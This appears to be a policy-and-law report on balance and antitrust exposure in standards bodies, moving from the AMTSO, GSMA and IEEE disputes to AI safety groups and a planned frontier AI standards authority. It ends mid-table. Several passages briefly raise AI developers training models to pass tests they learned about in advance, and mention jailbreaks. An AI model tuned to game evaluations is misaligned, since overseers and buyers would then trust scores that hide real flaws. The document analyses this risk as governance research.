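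Annex B contains a separate procedure for provisional American National Standards, for needs too urgent for the ordinary timetable. If a new kind of heater battery began to catch fire, an accredited body might want to issue a temporary requirement before finishing the full process. Only accredited bodies can use the procedure, so a group of manufacturers could not obtain ANSI's label by declaring an emergency. A provisional requirement can still keep a competitor's product off the market while in force, and the body that issued it would have a less complete record to show a court because outsiders have had less time to test its reasoning.

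## 2004 to 2020: disputes over what balance requires

ANSI can tell an accredited standards body to seek more users for a committee that has too few. Since 2004, such a shortage has also mattered in antitrust suits, because a federal statute made balance one of the conditions for avoiding the per se rule. A standards body can write notice periods and appeals into its rules, but its balance also depends on who joins and who votes. In three disputes between 2015 and 2020, companies and the Justice Department argued over whether one side had too much control.

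The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 protects standards bodies whose procedures have the five attributes named in the 1998 edition of Circular A-119, which did not explain balance. Congress's findings in the Act help a little by describing balance as a way to stop "any single group of interested persons" from dominating the work. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) also quotes the reasoning in a 2003 House report that non-profit bodies "serving a cross-section of an industry" were unlikely to behave anticompetitively. The Act sets no quota and assigns no agency to certify standards bodies, so a group may not learn whether it qualifies until someone sues it.

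### Security vendors and the companies that test them

NSS Labs tested endpoint protection software, which guards laptops and phones against attack. It sold reports comparing rival products and privately tested single products for their vendors. It belonged to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), founded in 2008. Most vendors of this software were also members, and they outnumbered the testing companies.

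In May 2018 AMTSO adopted a testing standard that left testers free to choose their own methods but required them to show vendors the test plan in advance. NSS Labs said this let vendors prepare their products for the particular threats in the test, so buyers would see good scores for software that still had serious flaws. In its foreword to the standard, AMTSO argued that opaque or unfair tests cost vendors money and distracted them from real threats, and that testing was more likely to be fair if testers and vendors communicated about it.

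NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, on 18 September 2018. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* sets out the allegations. NSS Labs alleged that vendors met at a San Francisco conference in February 2017 and agreed that AMTSO would write a standard and that they would refuse to deal with any tester who did not follow it. It alleged that a Symantec employee emailed AMTSO's members on 19 May 2018 to say that Symantec would follow this policy, and that other vendors announced the same policy at a meeting in Portland two days later. The company also alleged that testing companies could take part in AMTSO but that the vendors "easily outvoted" them, including when AMTSO adopted the standard.

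AMTSO asked the judge to dismiss the per se claims, arguing that the 2004 Act protected it. It said it had all five attributes, although it conceded that vendors outnumbered testers. Symantec and ESET wanted the judge to extend the protection to them as members.

The Justice Department had already opened a civil investigation into the matter in late February 2019, according to MLex's *Cybersecurity testing standards under antitrust scrutiny at Justice Department* (2019). On 26 June, the department filed its statement in the NSS Labs case, arguing that the judge could not simply accept AMTSO's word that it qualified for the exemption. It argued that AMTSO should have to prove this, because a standards body knows its own procedures best and because courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly. The department did not argue that AMTSO had broken the law, and it acknowledged that it knew of no earlier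 decision on who had to prove whether the exemption applied.

The filing also explained why balance mattered more than the other attributes. People who share an interest have little to disagree about, so they are unlikely to use hearings and appeals. A large enough majority can also satisfy a consensus rule without persuading anyone. If vendors hold 75 of 100 votes, they can meet a 70 per cent approval requirement without the support of any testers.

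Symantec and AMTSO filed replies, but ESET did not. According to the National Law Review, one objection was that the department was asking the court to "eviscerate" the Act. The objection had some merit on cost. If a plaintiff can put the exemption in doubt just by alleging that one group has most of the votes, a standards body may have to pay for much of an expensive lawsuit before it benefits from the Act. But the department's reading follows the text more closely, since Congress did not offer the exemption to every group that writes standards.

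On 13 August 2019 Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the complaint without settling the question. She thought there might be factual issues about whether the Act applied, and noted that AMTSO's standard governed the exchange of information between testers and vendors, not the method of testing. She did not need to resolve those issues because the per se claims failed anyway. The standard was voluntary and had a plausible rationale, and AMTSO had adopted it "in what appears to have been a legitimate vote". The department had treated the vendors' majority as a reason for doubt, but she did not think it made the vote suspect.

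The rule of reason claims failed because NSS Labs gave too few facts about the market. It had not identified substitutes for the products and tests it described, or shown that the defendants had market power. Freeman could not tell whether Symantec and ESET made up 1 per cent or 100 per cent of the vendors who might hire NSS Labs. ESET had voted against the standard, which made it an unlikely conspirator. Because NSS Labs was still testing products without giving notice, it also had trouble explaining how the standard itself, as opposed to the alleged boycott, had hurt it.

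Freeman allowed NSS Labs to amend its complaint. It did so in October, and the defendants moved to dismiss again. NSS Labs dropped the case the day before its response to that motion was due, according to Wilson Sonsini, Symantec's law firm. NSS Labs (2019) announced on 3 December that it had done so without prejudice, which left it free to sue again. TechTarget reported that NSS Labs had separately settled with CrowdStrike and, under that settlement, retracted test results it admitted were incomplete. No court ruled on whether a group in which vendors hold most of the votes can satisfy the Act.

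AI developers would be in the vendors' position if they wrote the rules for outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities. Advance notice of a test plan could help an evaluator avoid mistakes, such as running the model with the wrong settings, but it would also give the developer time to train the model to pass. If the developers agreed to grant access only to evaluators who followed their rules, their arrangement would be much like the one NSS Labs alleged.

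NSS Labs went on testing without the vendors' cooperation, but an evaluator who wants to examine an unreleased model, or a model without its safety filters, ordinarily needs the developer's permission. That dependence might help the evaluator prove the loss of access that Freeman found missing from the complaint. The evaluator would still need evidence that the developers acted together, because section 1 does not stop one company from setting its own terms for testers.

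Giving testers half the votes would not make such a body impartial either. Testers sell their services to the companies whose products they test, and Symantec had publicly accused NSS Labs of running a "pay to play" business. The people who rely on the results want accurate tests, and neither the testers nor the companies can be trusted to represent that interest.

### Mobile operators and the embedded SIM

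An embedded SIM, or eSIM, lets a phone download an operator's credentials over the internet, so customers can change operators without a new plastic card. Easier switching pushes operators to offer better terms. The main eSIM standard came from the GSMA, a trade association in London representing more than 750 mobile operators and over 350 other companies. Only operators could be full members or sit on its board.

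The GSMA had let phone manufacturers help write the standard, but the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) wrote to the association's lawyer that this gave them little control. Operators set the standard's requirements before the technical design began, and a committee of operators had to approve the result. One senior GSMA executive told an American operator that "we are merely the vehicle for you, our members to use". Another listed restrictions that manufacturers had accepted and said that very few of them would have been accepted in any other forum.

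Three features of the second version of the standard worried the department. Every compliant phone had to let an operator lock it to its network. A phone could not switch between operators automatically, for instance to find a stronger or cheaper signal. It also could not keep two operators' profiles active at once, although the department accepted that there were technical obstacles. Manufacturers had little choice but to follow the standard, because operators sold the vast majority of smartphones in the United States. An operator-controlled certification body, the PTCRB, tested phones for compliance and, until the department objected, had barred its members from distributing phones it had not certified.

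After the North American operators lost a vote to make a more durable lock mandatory in the third version, they started a separate process in their regional group, without manufacturers, to require it in North America. The department was concerned that the whole arrangement could be an agreement among competitors to limit what the market offered and so protect themselves from competition.

The GSMA responded by drafting new procedures, known as AA.35. Its lawyer, Cornell (2019), asked the department in *The GSM Association Request for Business Review Letter* whether it would challenge them.

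| Stage | Old process | AA.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | Operators only | Any company or organisation with a direct and material interest may join the group that writes the standard, whether or not it is a GSMA member |
| Approving the draft | Simple majority of all participants | The group seeks consensus; failing that, 71 per cent of votes cast |
| Final approval | Simple majority of an operator-only committee | Separate majorities of operators and non-operators |

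AA.35 also prevented operators from holding both the chair and the deputy chair of a group, required members to explain negative votes, and let anyone harmed by a procedural failure appeal to an independent panel of three. Changes to the procedures required the same two majorities.

The separate majorities matter most. Each side of the approving group has between 12 and 30 members, and each corporate group has one vote. With 30 operators and 12 other companies all voting yes or no, the operators need votes from seven of the 12. Adding operators would not change that, so the rule is a good defence against the packing that decided the vote in *Allied Tube*. Low turnout weakens it somewhat, because a quorum is only half of each side, and if only six non-operators vote, the operators need just four of them.

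Operators kept some advantages. Proposals for a new standard went first to the GSMA's Technology Group, which consisted of senior operator executives. Standards that concerned only operators stayed under the old procedure. A consumer organisation with a direct interest could join a drafting group, but only GSMA members could vote on final approval. Because each side could block the other, operators could still refuse a rule that made switching easier. If the two sides had deadlocked over the third version, the second version, which was written under the old process, would presumably have stayed in use.

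The department answered on 27 November 2019 with a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge proposed conduct. It said that it "presently has no intention to challenge" AA.35 if the GSMA adopted it, or to challenge standards made under AA.35 "based solely on the process" that produced them. The department thought the protections were sufficient to minimise the chance of self-dealing if the GSMA applied them as planned, but said the letter could not provide "an absolute safe harbor". It reserved the right to sue if the procedures proved anticompetitive in practice, and said it would look closely at whether the third version kept the mandatory locks and the limits on switching.

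The most useful lesson for other one-sided bodies is that the department did not accept participation alone as enough. Manufacturers at the GSMA were already attending meetings, designing the technology and voting on drafts, but the department was satisfied only when they also gained a share of the final decision and of the power to change the rules. The department wrote its letter before the GSMA had used the new procedures, so the letter is not evidence that they worked. The letter also followed an extensive investigation that uncovered embarrassing internal emails, and a body under less pressure might not have given up as much.

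### What the law demands

In September 2019, between the AMTSO filing and the GSMA letter, Contreras published a comparison of balance rules, which found that standards bodies meant quite different things by "balance". ASTM International requires voting users, consumers and general-interest members together to equal or outnumber producers before a committee may ballot a standard. Producers can therefore hold up to half of the votes, more than ANSI's one-third benchmark for safety standards, but ASTM's rule is compulsory. At the other extreme, the IETF relies on being open to everyone.

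He read *Allied Tube* as prohibiting deliberate imbalance, not as requiring standards bodies to achieve balance. A body dominated by one group would lose the benefits of the Act, but would not violate antitrust law for that reason alone.

The department's filing about AMTSO is compatible with this because it concerned only who could claim the exemption. The GSMA letter is harder to reconcile with it, because the department saw a possible violation even though nobody had packed a meeting and the operators had mostly used powers that the association's own rules gave them. But besides the imbalance, the department pointed to the operators' power to make manufacturers comply and to particular restrictions that seemed to protect operators from competition. The letter therefore does not show that the department would have pursued a harmless standard made in the same way.

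Contreras later moved a little towards the department's position. In *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021) cited the GSMA matter and *Allied Tube* as examples of the minimum that binds every standards body. They saw "some indications" that a body might have to actively secure a basic level of balance as well as refrain from bias. They expected the minimum to be higher for bodies that write safety standards or hold power over a whole industry than for small consortia. They still held that failing to meet ANSI's rules or the Circular is not in itself an antitrust violation. Since the GSMA changed its rules voluntarily and no judge reviewed the department's theory, the case for a duty to take active steps remains weak.

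The department's position was also less stable than the GSMA letter might suggest. In 2015 it had reviewed a new patent policy at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an engineering association whose standards include those for wireless networks. The policy set out what owners of essential patents could demand from companies that used the standards. Critics said companies that wanted lower royalties had taken over the process, particularly the temporary committee that drafted the policy.

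The U.S. Department of Justice (2015) took the complaint seriously but found enough safeguards elsewhere in the process. IEEE had published four drafts and received 680 comments on them. Its patent committee approved the final text by three votes to two, its standards board by 14 to five and the board above that by nine to three. The association's directors had yet to vote. Everyone who voted had a fiduciary duty to act in IEEE's best interests. The department could not conclude that the process raised antitrust concerns. Baron and colleagues observe that the department did not discuss the critics' complaint about the composition of the bodies that voted.

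That is a much more lenient test than the one the GSMA faced four years later. Several rounds of comment and voting show that opponents had a chance to speak, but a second or third vote adds little if the same interest controls each board. A fiduciary duty helps only if the people voting can put IEEE's interests ahead of their employers'.

In September 2020, under different leadership, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) took what it called "the extraordinary step" of supplementing its 2015 letter. It complained that people had wrongly cited that letter as an endorsement of IEEE's policy, and said that law and policy on patents had since changed. Baron and colleagues report that the department also recalled concerns about a lack of balance in IEEE's process and encouraged the association to consider further changes to its policy. Seven months later, the department restored the 2015 letter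 and reclassified the 2020 one as part of its advocacy work, according to MLex's *US DOJ restores 2015 business review letter on IEEE's patent policy* (2021).

The votes at IEEE had not changed in the meantime. Baron and colleagues attribute the department's interest in balance in those years mainly to its concern for patent owners. Qualcomm, a large patent licensor, had helped to fund the research centre of one of the authors, which gave him an indirect stake in patent owners' interests. Whatever the department's motive, a standards body would have been wrong to rely on either letter as a settled account of the law.

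The disputes also show that someone has to choose which interests to balance before judging whether a group is balanced. The department was concerned with vendors and testers at AMTSO, operators and manufacturers at the GSMA, and patent owners and manufacturers at IEEE. A group that is balanced on one of these lines could still be one-sided on another. An AI safety body made up equally of large and small AI developers, for instance, would have no members from outside the industry.

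### Who sits on the committees

There is little evidence on whether balance rules produce balanced committees, and most of it is old. Contreras relied on Robert Hamilton, a law professor who described ASTM's practice in 1978. Hamilton found that the formal voting committees met their quotas, but smaller working groups, made up largely of people from industry, did much of the detailed drafting. His impression, based on ASTM alone, was of "extensive industrial participation in and domination of the process". FTC staff reached a similar conclusion in 1983, noting that standards bodies seldom applied quotas to working groups and often put people in the wrong category.

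Hamilton reported that manufacturers made up about 6.5 per cent of the members of the National Fire Protection Association, the body in *Allied Tube*, and insurance companies 11 per cent. But the members who attended a meeting decided its votes, so these shares were a poor guide to who could control the outcome. At the 1980 meeting, the steel companies' 230 recruits accounted for about 29 per cent of the 784 votes, if all of them voted as planned.

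Consumers are often the hardest group to recruit. A 2019 study for the European Commission, which Contreras helped to write, reported that some standards bodies had difficulty persuading them to give their time. ISO's records also show a shortage of consumer participants. The shortage does not seem to come from hostility to balance, since 89 per cent of the people surveyed in the 2019 study thought that standards bodies should ensure it when considering a major change of policy.

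Quotas also have drawbacks. They can give a tiny group as many votes as a large one, and a person who fills a consumer seat may not share most consumers' views. In 2019, ISO told its national members not to use quotas, because technical sectors differ too much for a general rule. It still expected them to seek balance and guard against dominance.

Hamilton's account suggests that a quota on the final ballot can stop producers from passing a standard alone but still let them write most of it. Judging a particular body would require knowing who drafted the text, who attended, who paid the attendees and how the votes were divided. Finding out whether quotas improve the standards themselves would require comparing the work of similar committees with and without quotas.

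## 2023 to 2026: how existing AI safety bodies compare

Several groups write tests, recommendations and security guidance for AI. Their published rules show who controls the decisions, but seldom who did the drafting. Only AI companies govern the Frontier Model Forum. MLCommons and the Coalition for Secure AI let outsiders do much of the technical work but give most formal votes to companies or sponsors. None of the three publishes a limit on the share of votes one interest category may hold.

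### Six companies and six seats

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is a non-profit in the tax category for business leagues. Its *Our mission* page states that member firms fund it through fees and that their representatives make up its operating board. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names six board members, one from each company, most of them in policy or governance jobs.

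To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum's *Membership* page also requires applicants to acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks to public safety and society, publish their guidelines for managing those risks, and have a review process that can delay or suspend a release. They must also support outside safety research and help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The page does not give the fee. The Forum's operating revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million, or an average of $500,000 a member if its six members supplied all of it.

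These conditions suit a group whose members exchange dangerous information, but they are hard to reconcile with openness as OMB and ANSI define it. A hospital that relies on AI, a consumer organisation or an independent tester cannot join, even if a recommendation directly affects it. The board is just as one-sided, because all six companies on it build the products that a safety standard would govern. Their interests are not identical, however, since Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to other companies' models.

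Outside experts contribute through the Forum's bi-monthly meetings, where they discuss threats, tests and safeguards with its members' biosafety specialists. The meetings helped inform three briefs, including one from May 2025 on when a model's biological abilities may call for more testing or stronger protection. The annual report says that brief highlights "emerging industry consensus". The report does not mention outside experts having a vote.

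The Forum's public pages on its mission, membership and publications also do not set out a notice period for new projects, a right to comment on drafts or a way to appeal. The Forum may have internal rules on all of these, but an outsider who thinks a recommendation is unfair has no published procedure to use.

### The Forum and antitrust law

The Frontier Model Forum has published little about its antitrust position, and most of that concerns an information-sharing agreement its members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards), threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary, narrow and open only to member firms, and says the Forum worked with the members' lawyers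 to establish "necessary legal protections". In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* said its legal and technical arrangements protected intellectual property while "ensuring antitrust compliance". Neither page reproduces the agreement or lists the subjects members must avoid.

Some of the information is more commercially sensitive than the rest. A report of a new jailbreak helps a rival repair its model and reveals little about the sender's business. A report that an unreleased model can help someone make a pathogen may also reveal how far the sender's research has progressed, and the FTC warns competitors about discussing research plans. Companies can reduce that risk by limiting what they send and who reads it, but adding consumers to the Forum's board would not reduce it.

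*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI developers from cooperating even when cooperation is demonstrably beneficial. This risk has not stopped the Forum's members from sharing jailbreaks and safety protocols, but it could still discourage a broader agreement, such as one on when to delay a release.

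Restricting the information to members raises a different legal question. In the 1985 stationery case, the Supreme Court said that expelling a competitor is more suspect when the group controls something competitors need. A small developer might argue that it needs the members' warnings to keep its model safe, but it would have to show that it could not get them elsewhere. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers, which would weaken that argument.

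### A benchmark that volunteers help to write

MLCommons is a non-profit engineering consortium that grew out of a project to measure the speed of AI hardware and software. It has more than 125 members, including companies and academics. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, tests chatbots with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in 12 categories, from violent crime to bad medical advice, and grades the results on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent.

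*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that a working group open to everyone developed the benchmark and made design decisions, such as which hazards to test, by consensus. MLCommons contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions. The group meets for half an hour every Monday, and MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* page says that volunteers need no previous experience or education.

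Full membership of MLCommons is less open. A company with at least 500 employees pays $90,000 a year plus a joining fee of the same amount, according to MLCommons' *Get Involved* page, which also listed a price rise for June 2025. A company with 10 to 499 employees pays $18,000 a year plus an $18,000 joining fee. Both can vote, as can academics, who pay nothing. A non-profit or government organisation generally pays the same as a company of its size but cannot vote. A large consumer organisation would therefore pay as much as a large AI developer but have less influence. It could join the AILuminate working group for free, so the cost matters mainly for decisions made above that group.

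MLCommons says that its board balances academia, small companies and large companies. This mix is more varied than the Forum's board, but it leaves out consumers and other non-commercial users as a category. The benchmark paper's author list gives a rough idea of who did the work. More than half of the 22 main authors list companies as affiliations, including Nvidia, Meta and Google DeepMind, while five list MLCommons itself and only three list universities. The longer list of contributors includes people from NASA, the European Commission's AI Office and Tattle Civic Tech, a civic technology group. Authorship does not show how much each person influenced a decision, and a consensus process leaves no vote count to check.

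The working group's page lists two chairs: Joaquin Vanschoren, who teaches at Eindhoven University of Technology, and Peter Mattson, a Google engineer and the president of MLCommons. Google sells the kind of chatbot that the benchmark grades. Outsiders can see this potential conflict because MLCommons publishes the chairs' employers, but the page includes no rule for when a chair must step aside.

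The benchmark also has penalties. A company that advertises its grade must not, for example, change the tested system's safety features or use results from an outdated version for safety claims. A company that breaks the rules, even by accident, can lose the use of the benchmark's trademarks or be permanently banned. The passage on penalties doesn't mention a hearing or an appeal.

A ban would do little damage while few buyers consult the grades, but MLCommons (2026) now invites organisations to use AILuminate's risk labels when they assess AI vendors. If buyers come to insist on a label, a banned company will be in much the same position as a manufacturer that could not get a seal for its gas burner or walk-in cooler. A company that gets a bad grade will also have trouble checking it, because MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them.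 An appeal would be useful here partly because an independent panel could read those prompts in confidence.

### One vote for each sponsor

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) works on protecting AI systems from attacks, such as theft of a model or tampering with its training data. Its founding charter (CoSAI, 2024) excludes harmful content, bias and the use of AI to write malware. CoSAI could therefore recommend how to protect a dangerous model from theft, but deciding whether a company should release the model would be largely outside its scope.

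CoSAI operates under OASIS, an established standards consortium, and must follow its rules, so it has more published procedure than the Forum or MLCommons. Anyone may contribute documents or code after signing a licence agreement. Drafts and discussions are public, and OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022) forbid projects from conducting official business or technical discussion on private systems.

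Sponsors control the final decision on CoSAI's official work products. According to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* page, each sponsor appoints one voting member of the governing board, which approves those products. A technical steering committee has one more vote on the board. CoSAI's governance document (2024, updated October 2025) requires the committee to choose its representative from the members who do not represent sponsors. If CoSAI had 20 sponsors, people from outside those organisations would hold one of the board's 21 votes.

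Outsiders have a somewhat larger role on the technical committee, where CoSAI reserves seats for people from universities, non-profits and government. It guarantees at least two of these seats and allows up to one for each active workstream, of which there are currently four. The remaining seats belong to founding and premier sponsors. According to CoSAI, the two bodies' four co-chairs in July 2026 were from Google, Cisco, IBM and Anthropic.

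This arrangement does not necessarily let AI developers dominate, because any organisation may apply to be a sponsor, and a bank that buys AI has different interests from a company that sells it. But CoSAI balances votes by organisation rather than by interest, so ten AI developers could each hold a seat on the technical committee, even though no company may hold two.

OASIS requires a project to give contributors at least 14 days' notice before its board votes on an official release, much less than the 45 days ANSI normally allows for comments on a draft. Editors must evaluate and respond to proposed changes, but the rules do not give every objector a right to written reasons. CoSAI uses "lazy consensus", which treats silence as agreement, for routine work. Finished work instead needs approval by a majority of the technical committee and then by the board.

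Contributors have a limited but useful right to appeal. If the board shuts them out of a meeting or decision, they can complain to an OASIS administrator, who, unlike the board, does not represent a sponsor. They can also appeal against the administrator's actions. The rules do not expressly extend this right to a contributor who took part but thinks the board ignored a technical objection.

### The published rules compared

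In the table, "not published" means that the body's public membership and governance pages contain no rule. The body may still have a private one.

| Attribute | Frontier Model Forum | MLCommons, for AILuminate | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Only firms able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale may join; outside experts advise | Anyone may join the working group; most organisations pay for full membership | Anyone may contribute; organisations pay to become sponsors |
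| Balance | AI companies hold all six board seats | Board mixes academia with small and large companies; limits by interest not published | One board vote per sponsor, plus one for the technical committee; no limit by interest |
| Due process | Not published | Open weekly meetings; notice periods and duty to answer objections not published | Public records; 14 days' notice before a vote on a release |
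| Appeals process | Not published | Not published | Appeal to OASIS for people shut out of a meeting or decision |
| Consensus | Voting rule not published | Working group decides by consensus; definition not published | Board normally seeks consensus; project specifications need a special majority |

CoSAI comes closest to the federal definition, mainly because it adopted rules that OASIS had already written, but it is weak on balance. MLCommons has an open working group but publishes too little about objections and appeals for an outsider to judge whether it meets the definition. The Forum's published rules conflict with openness and balance, and supplying the missing details on appeals or voting would not change that.

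### Public agencies and national votes

Officials at NIST, the government's standards laboratory, decide the content of its AI guidance, so there is no membership vote to balance, but NIST does ask for public comments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists its responses to NIST's 2024 draft guidance on the misuse of AI models and 2025 outline for a standard on testing and evaluation. In March 2026, the Forum also answered questions about the security of AI agents from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Any critic of the Forum could have responded to the same requests, but the Forum publishes no equivalent process for public comment on its own briefs.

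NIST does not sell AI models, so guidance it decides on independently is not an agreement between competitors. It still depends on industry for information, however. Both the Forum and MLCommons joined the consortium NIST set up to help develop AI safety measurements. If AI developers supply most of the detailed evidence, a public comment period may not correct the imbalance, because outsiders can seldom test unreleased models.

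The main international work on AI standards takes place in SC 42, a subcommittee that ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). People join it through their national standards bodies. In the United States, INCITS/AI prepares the national position. It is a committee of INCITS, an information technology standards body that ANSI accredits. The Essential Requirements apply to the American National Standards that INCITS develops, but separate ANSI procedures govern the American position at ISO.

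Balance within the national committee matters because each country has a single vote on a draft international standard. If AI developers win a close argument against users in the American committee, the United States votes the developers' way, and the international count does not include the users' opposition.

MLCommons tells people who want to influence SC 42 that they can also join its own working group, whose benchmarks and methods inform the international work, without going through the formal ISO process. This makes it easier for small research groups to contribute, but some of the substance of an international standard may then come from a group with few published procedures. The national committees can still change the text later.

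### Research, warnings and requirements

The Forum's failure to meet the federal definition matters less than the table might suggest, because the Forum has so far not presented any of its publications as a standard that members must follow. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. It also manages a $12 million research fund, whose grantees include the team that developed a 322-question test of whether a model can help with laboratory work on viruses.

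A developer that disagrees with a research report can criticise or ignore it. Biased authors may give readers bad advice, but their report does not by itself keep anyone out of the market. The American Petroleum Institute won its case over sucker rods for a similar reason. The research fund could become more of a concern if a test it paid for later became compulsory, because AI developers would have helped finance the people who wrote the test.

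Openness can do harm when companies share warnings. If the Frontier Model Forum invited public comment on a working jailbreak, it would reveal the method to attackers. The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes voluntary sharing, which can be informal, from incident reporting, which involves a formal notification. Neither requires a vote by a balanced committee, because neither sets a rule for other companies' products. The useful safeguards are limits on what the companies exchange, backed by records that a lawyer or regulator can inspect.

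A safety requirement is different because it can take away other people's choices. Suppose the Forum's members made their biosafety threshold a rule, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all rent out computing power, agreed not to host any model above it without certain safeguards. A small developer that depended on them would be in the position of Radiant Burners, whose customers allegedly could not get gas. Even if the threshold were right, the developer would have had no notice of it, no part in choosing it and no published way to appeal. The members would also struggle to show a court that they had chosen the threshold for safety and not to hold back a rival.

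A requirement that binds only the members can also restrict competition. If the members agreed to postpone a type of model, customers would lose a product that at least one member might have sold. A balanced committee and a public record could help show that the delay had a real safety purpose, but they could not make an agreement lawful if it was meant to restrict output.

A recommendation can gain this kind of force gradually, without a formal decision to make it binding. The Forum already requires its members to have a review process that can halt a release, and that requirement will matter more if companies need membership to receive warnings or reassure customers. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, recommends a concerted effort to include outside experts and affected groups as guidance on AI becomes binding. It considers this especially important because AI standards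 involve value judgments, such as what counts as harmful discrimination. Engineers from AI companies may know how often a model gives dangerous advice, but that does not entitle them to decide alone how much danger the public should accept.

Three of the Forum's six members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, may soon make that kind of decision through their planned joint authority. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority is modeled on FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulator.

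## Autumn 2026: the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

FINRA writes rules for American brokerage firms and disciplines those that break them. The industry pays for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted federal oversight for their own standards body too, but by late September 2026, according to Stan, they were planning to set it up without any.

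### How the plan lost its supervisor

The proposals that led to the plan gave the government a large role. On the legal website Lawfare, Thomas (2026) recounts proposing in April that the government regulate AI through a federally supervised body like FINRA. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published their own proposals for federal regulation two months later, and Google's copied FINRA's structure.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed with a personal essay on 14 July, calling for an American-led body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for cybersecurity and biological threats. Hassabis expected most of the funding to come from industry, because large-scale testing needs scarce engineers and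 a lot of computing power.

The Trump administration was considering a similar watchdog that month. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what the watchdog would test, who would fund it or what part the SEC would play. A draft executive order then got too little support inside the administration, and the supervised version stalled.

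On 15 September, OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body and traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had started before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

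The details rest on weaker evidence. The tentative name, the launch date of late 2026 or early 2027 and the claim that the government would not oversee the authority all come from unnamed people cited in the same news outlet's story of 24 September. Stan summarised the story but did not independently verify it. The unnamed people also said that the working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. According to later reports, the authority would set standards for pre-release tests and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The reports did not explain how it would enforce anything.

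As of early December, the companies do not appear to have published a charter or member list, named a chief executive, or announced a launch. The founders could still change any part of the plan.

### What supervision does for FINRA

FINRA and its predecessors relied on people from the industry to write rules, inspect firms, investigate violations and expel members. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organisation, calls the SEC the "public backstop" to this arrangement. The SEC supervises the self-regulator, reviews its rules and keeps authority over consequential decisions.

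Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as later amended, FINRA must file proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for public comment, and most significant rules need the SEC's approval before they take effect. The Act also forbids rules that burden competition more than its purposes require. If large brokers persuaded FINRA to adopt a rule that small brokers could not afford to follow, the small brokers could raise objections with the SEC, which has to consider competition, before the rule did any damage.

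Under FINRA's by-laws, board members from outside the securities industry outnumber the industry's representatives. A firm that FINRA disciplines can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court.

| Safeguard | At FINRA | In the reported plan |
|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | The SEC oversees FINRA and reviews its rules | Absent |
| Public board members | They outnumber industry members | Unknown |
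| Notice and comment | The SEC publishes proposed rules and takes comments | No agency review; a private comment period is possible |
| Appeals | Within FINRA, then to the SEC and the courts | No appeal to an agency; an internal appeal is possible |

The founders could partly restore three of these safeguards with a charter that reserves a majority of board seats for people outside the industry, requires drafts to be published and creates an appeals panel. But this private panel would be created by the body whose decisions it reviewed, and the founders could later amend the charter, whereas FINRA cannot end the SEC's oversight that way.

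Supervision also affects how antitrust law treats a self-regulator. In *Silver*, the New York Stock Exchange could argue that a federal statute excused some of its restraints, but it lost because it had given no hearing. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed exchanges to fix brokers' commissions, which would ordinarily be illegal per se, because Congress had put those rates under the SEC's active review. A private AI authority with no statute behind it could not use either argument. By dropping federal oversight, the three companies would give up both a check on their power and their best chance of an implied exemption from the Sherman Act.

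FINRA's membership is also nearly compulsory, since federal law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to join. An AI developer could ignore the planned authority, at least at first. This would make the authority a weaker regulator but also reduce its antitrust risk, because courts are more lenient towards a standard that buyers and rivals can disregard. This would change if insurers, large customers or government agencies began to insist on the authority's approval.

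FINRA still has critics even though the SEC supervises it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that a similar body may suit AI, which changes faster than federal agencies usually write rules, but recalls that the publication earlier argued for abolishing such bodies as opaque and unaccountable. A body that answers only to its founders will have more trouble than FINRA in rebutting that complaint.

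### The five attributes applied to the plan

The plan cannot yet be rated "met" on any of the five attributes in Circular A-119, the federal policy on private standards. Most are rated "unknown" because the body does not exist yet.

| Attribute | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Unknown | No published rule says who may join, comment or attend |
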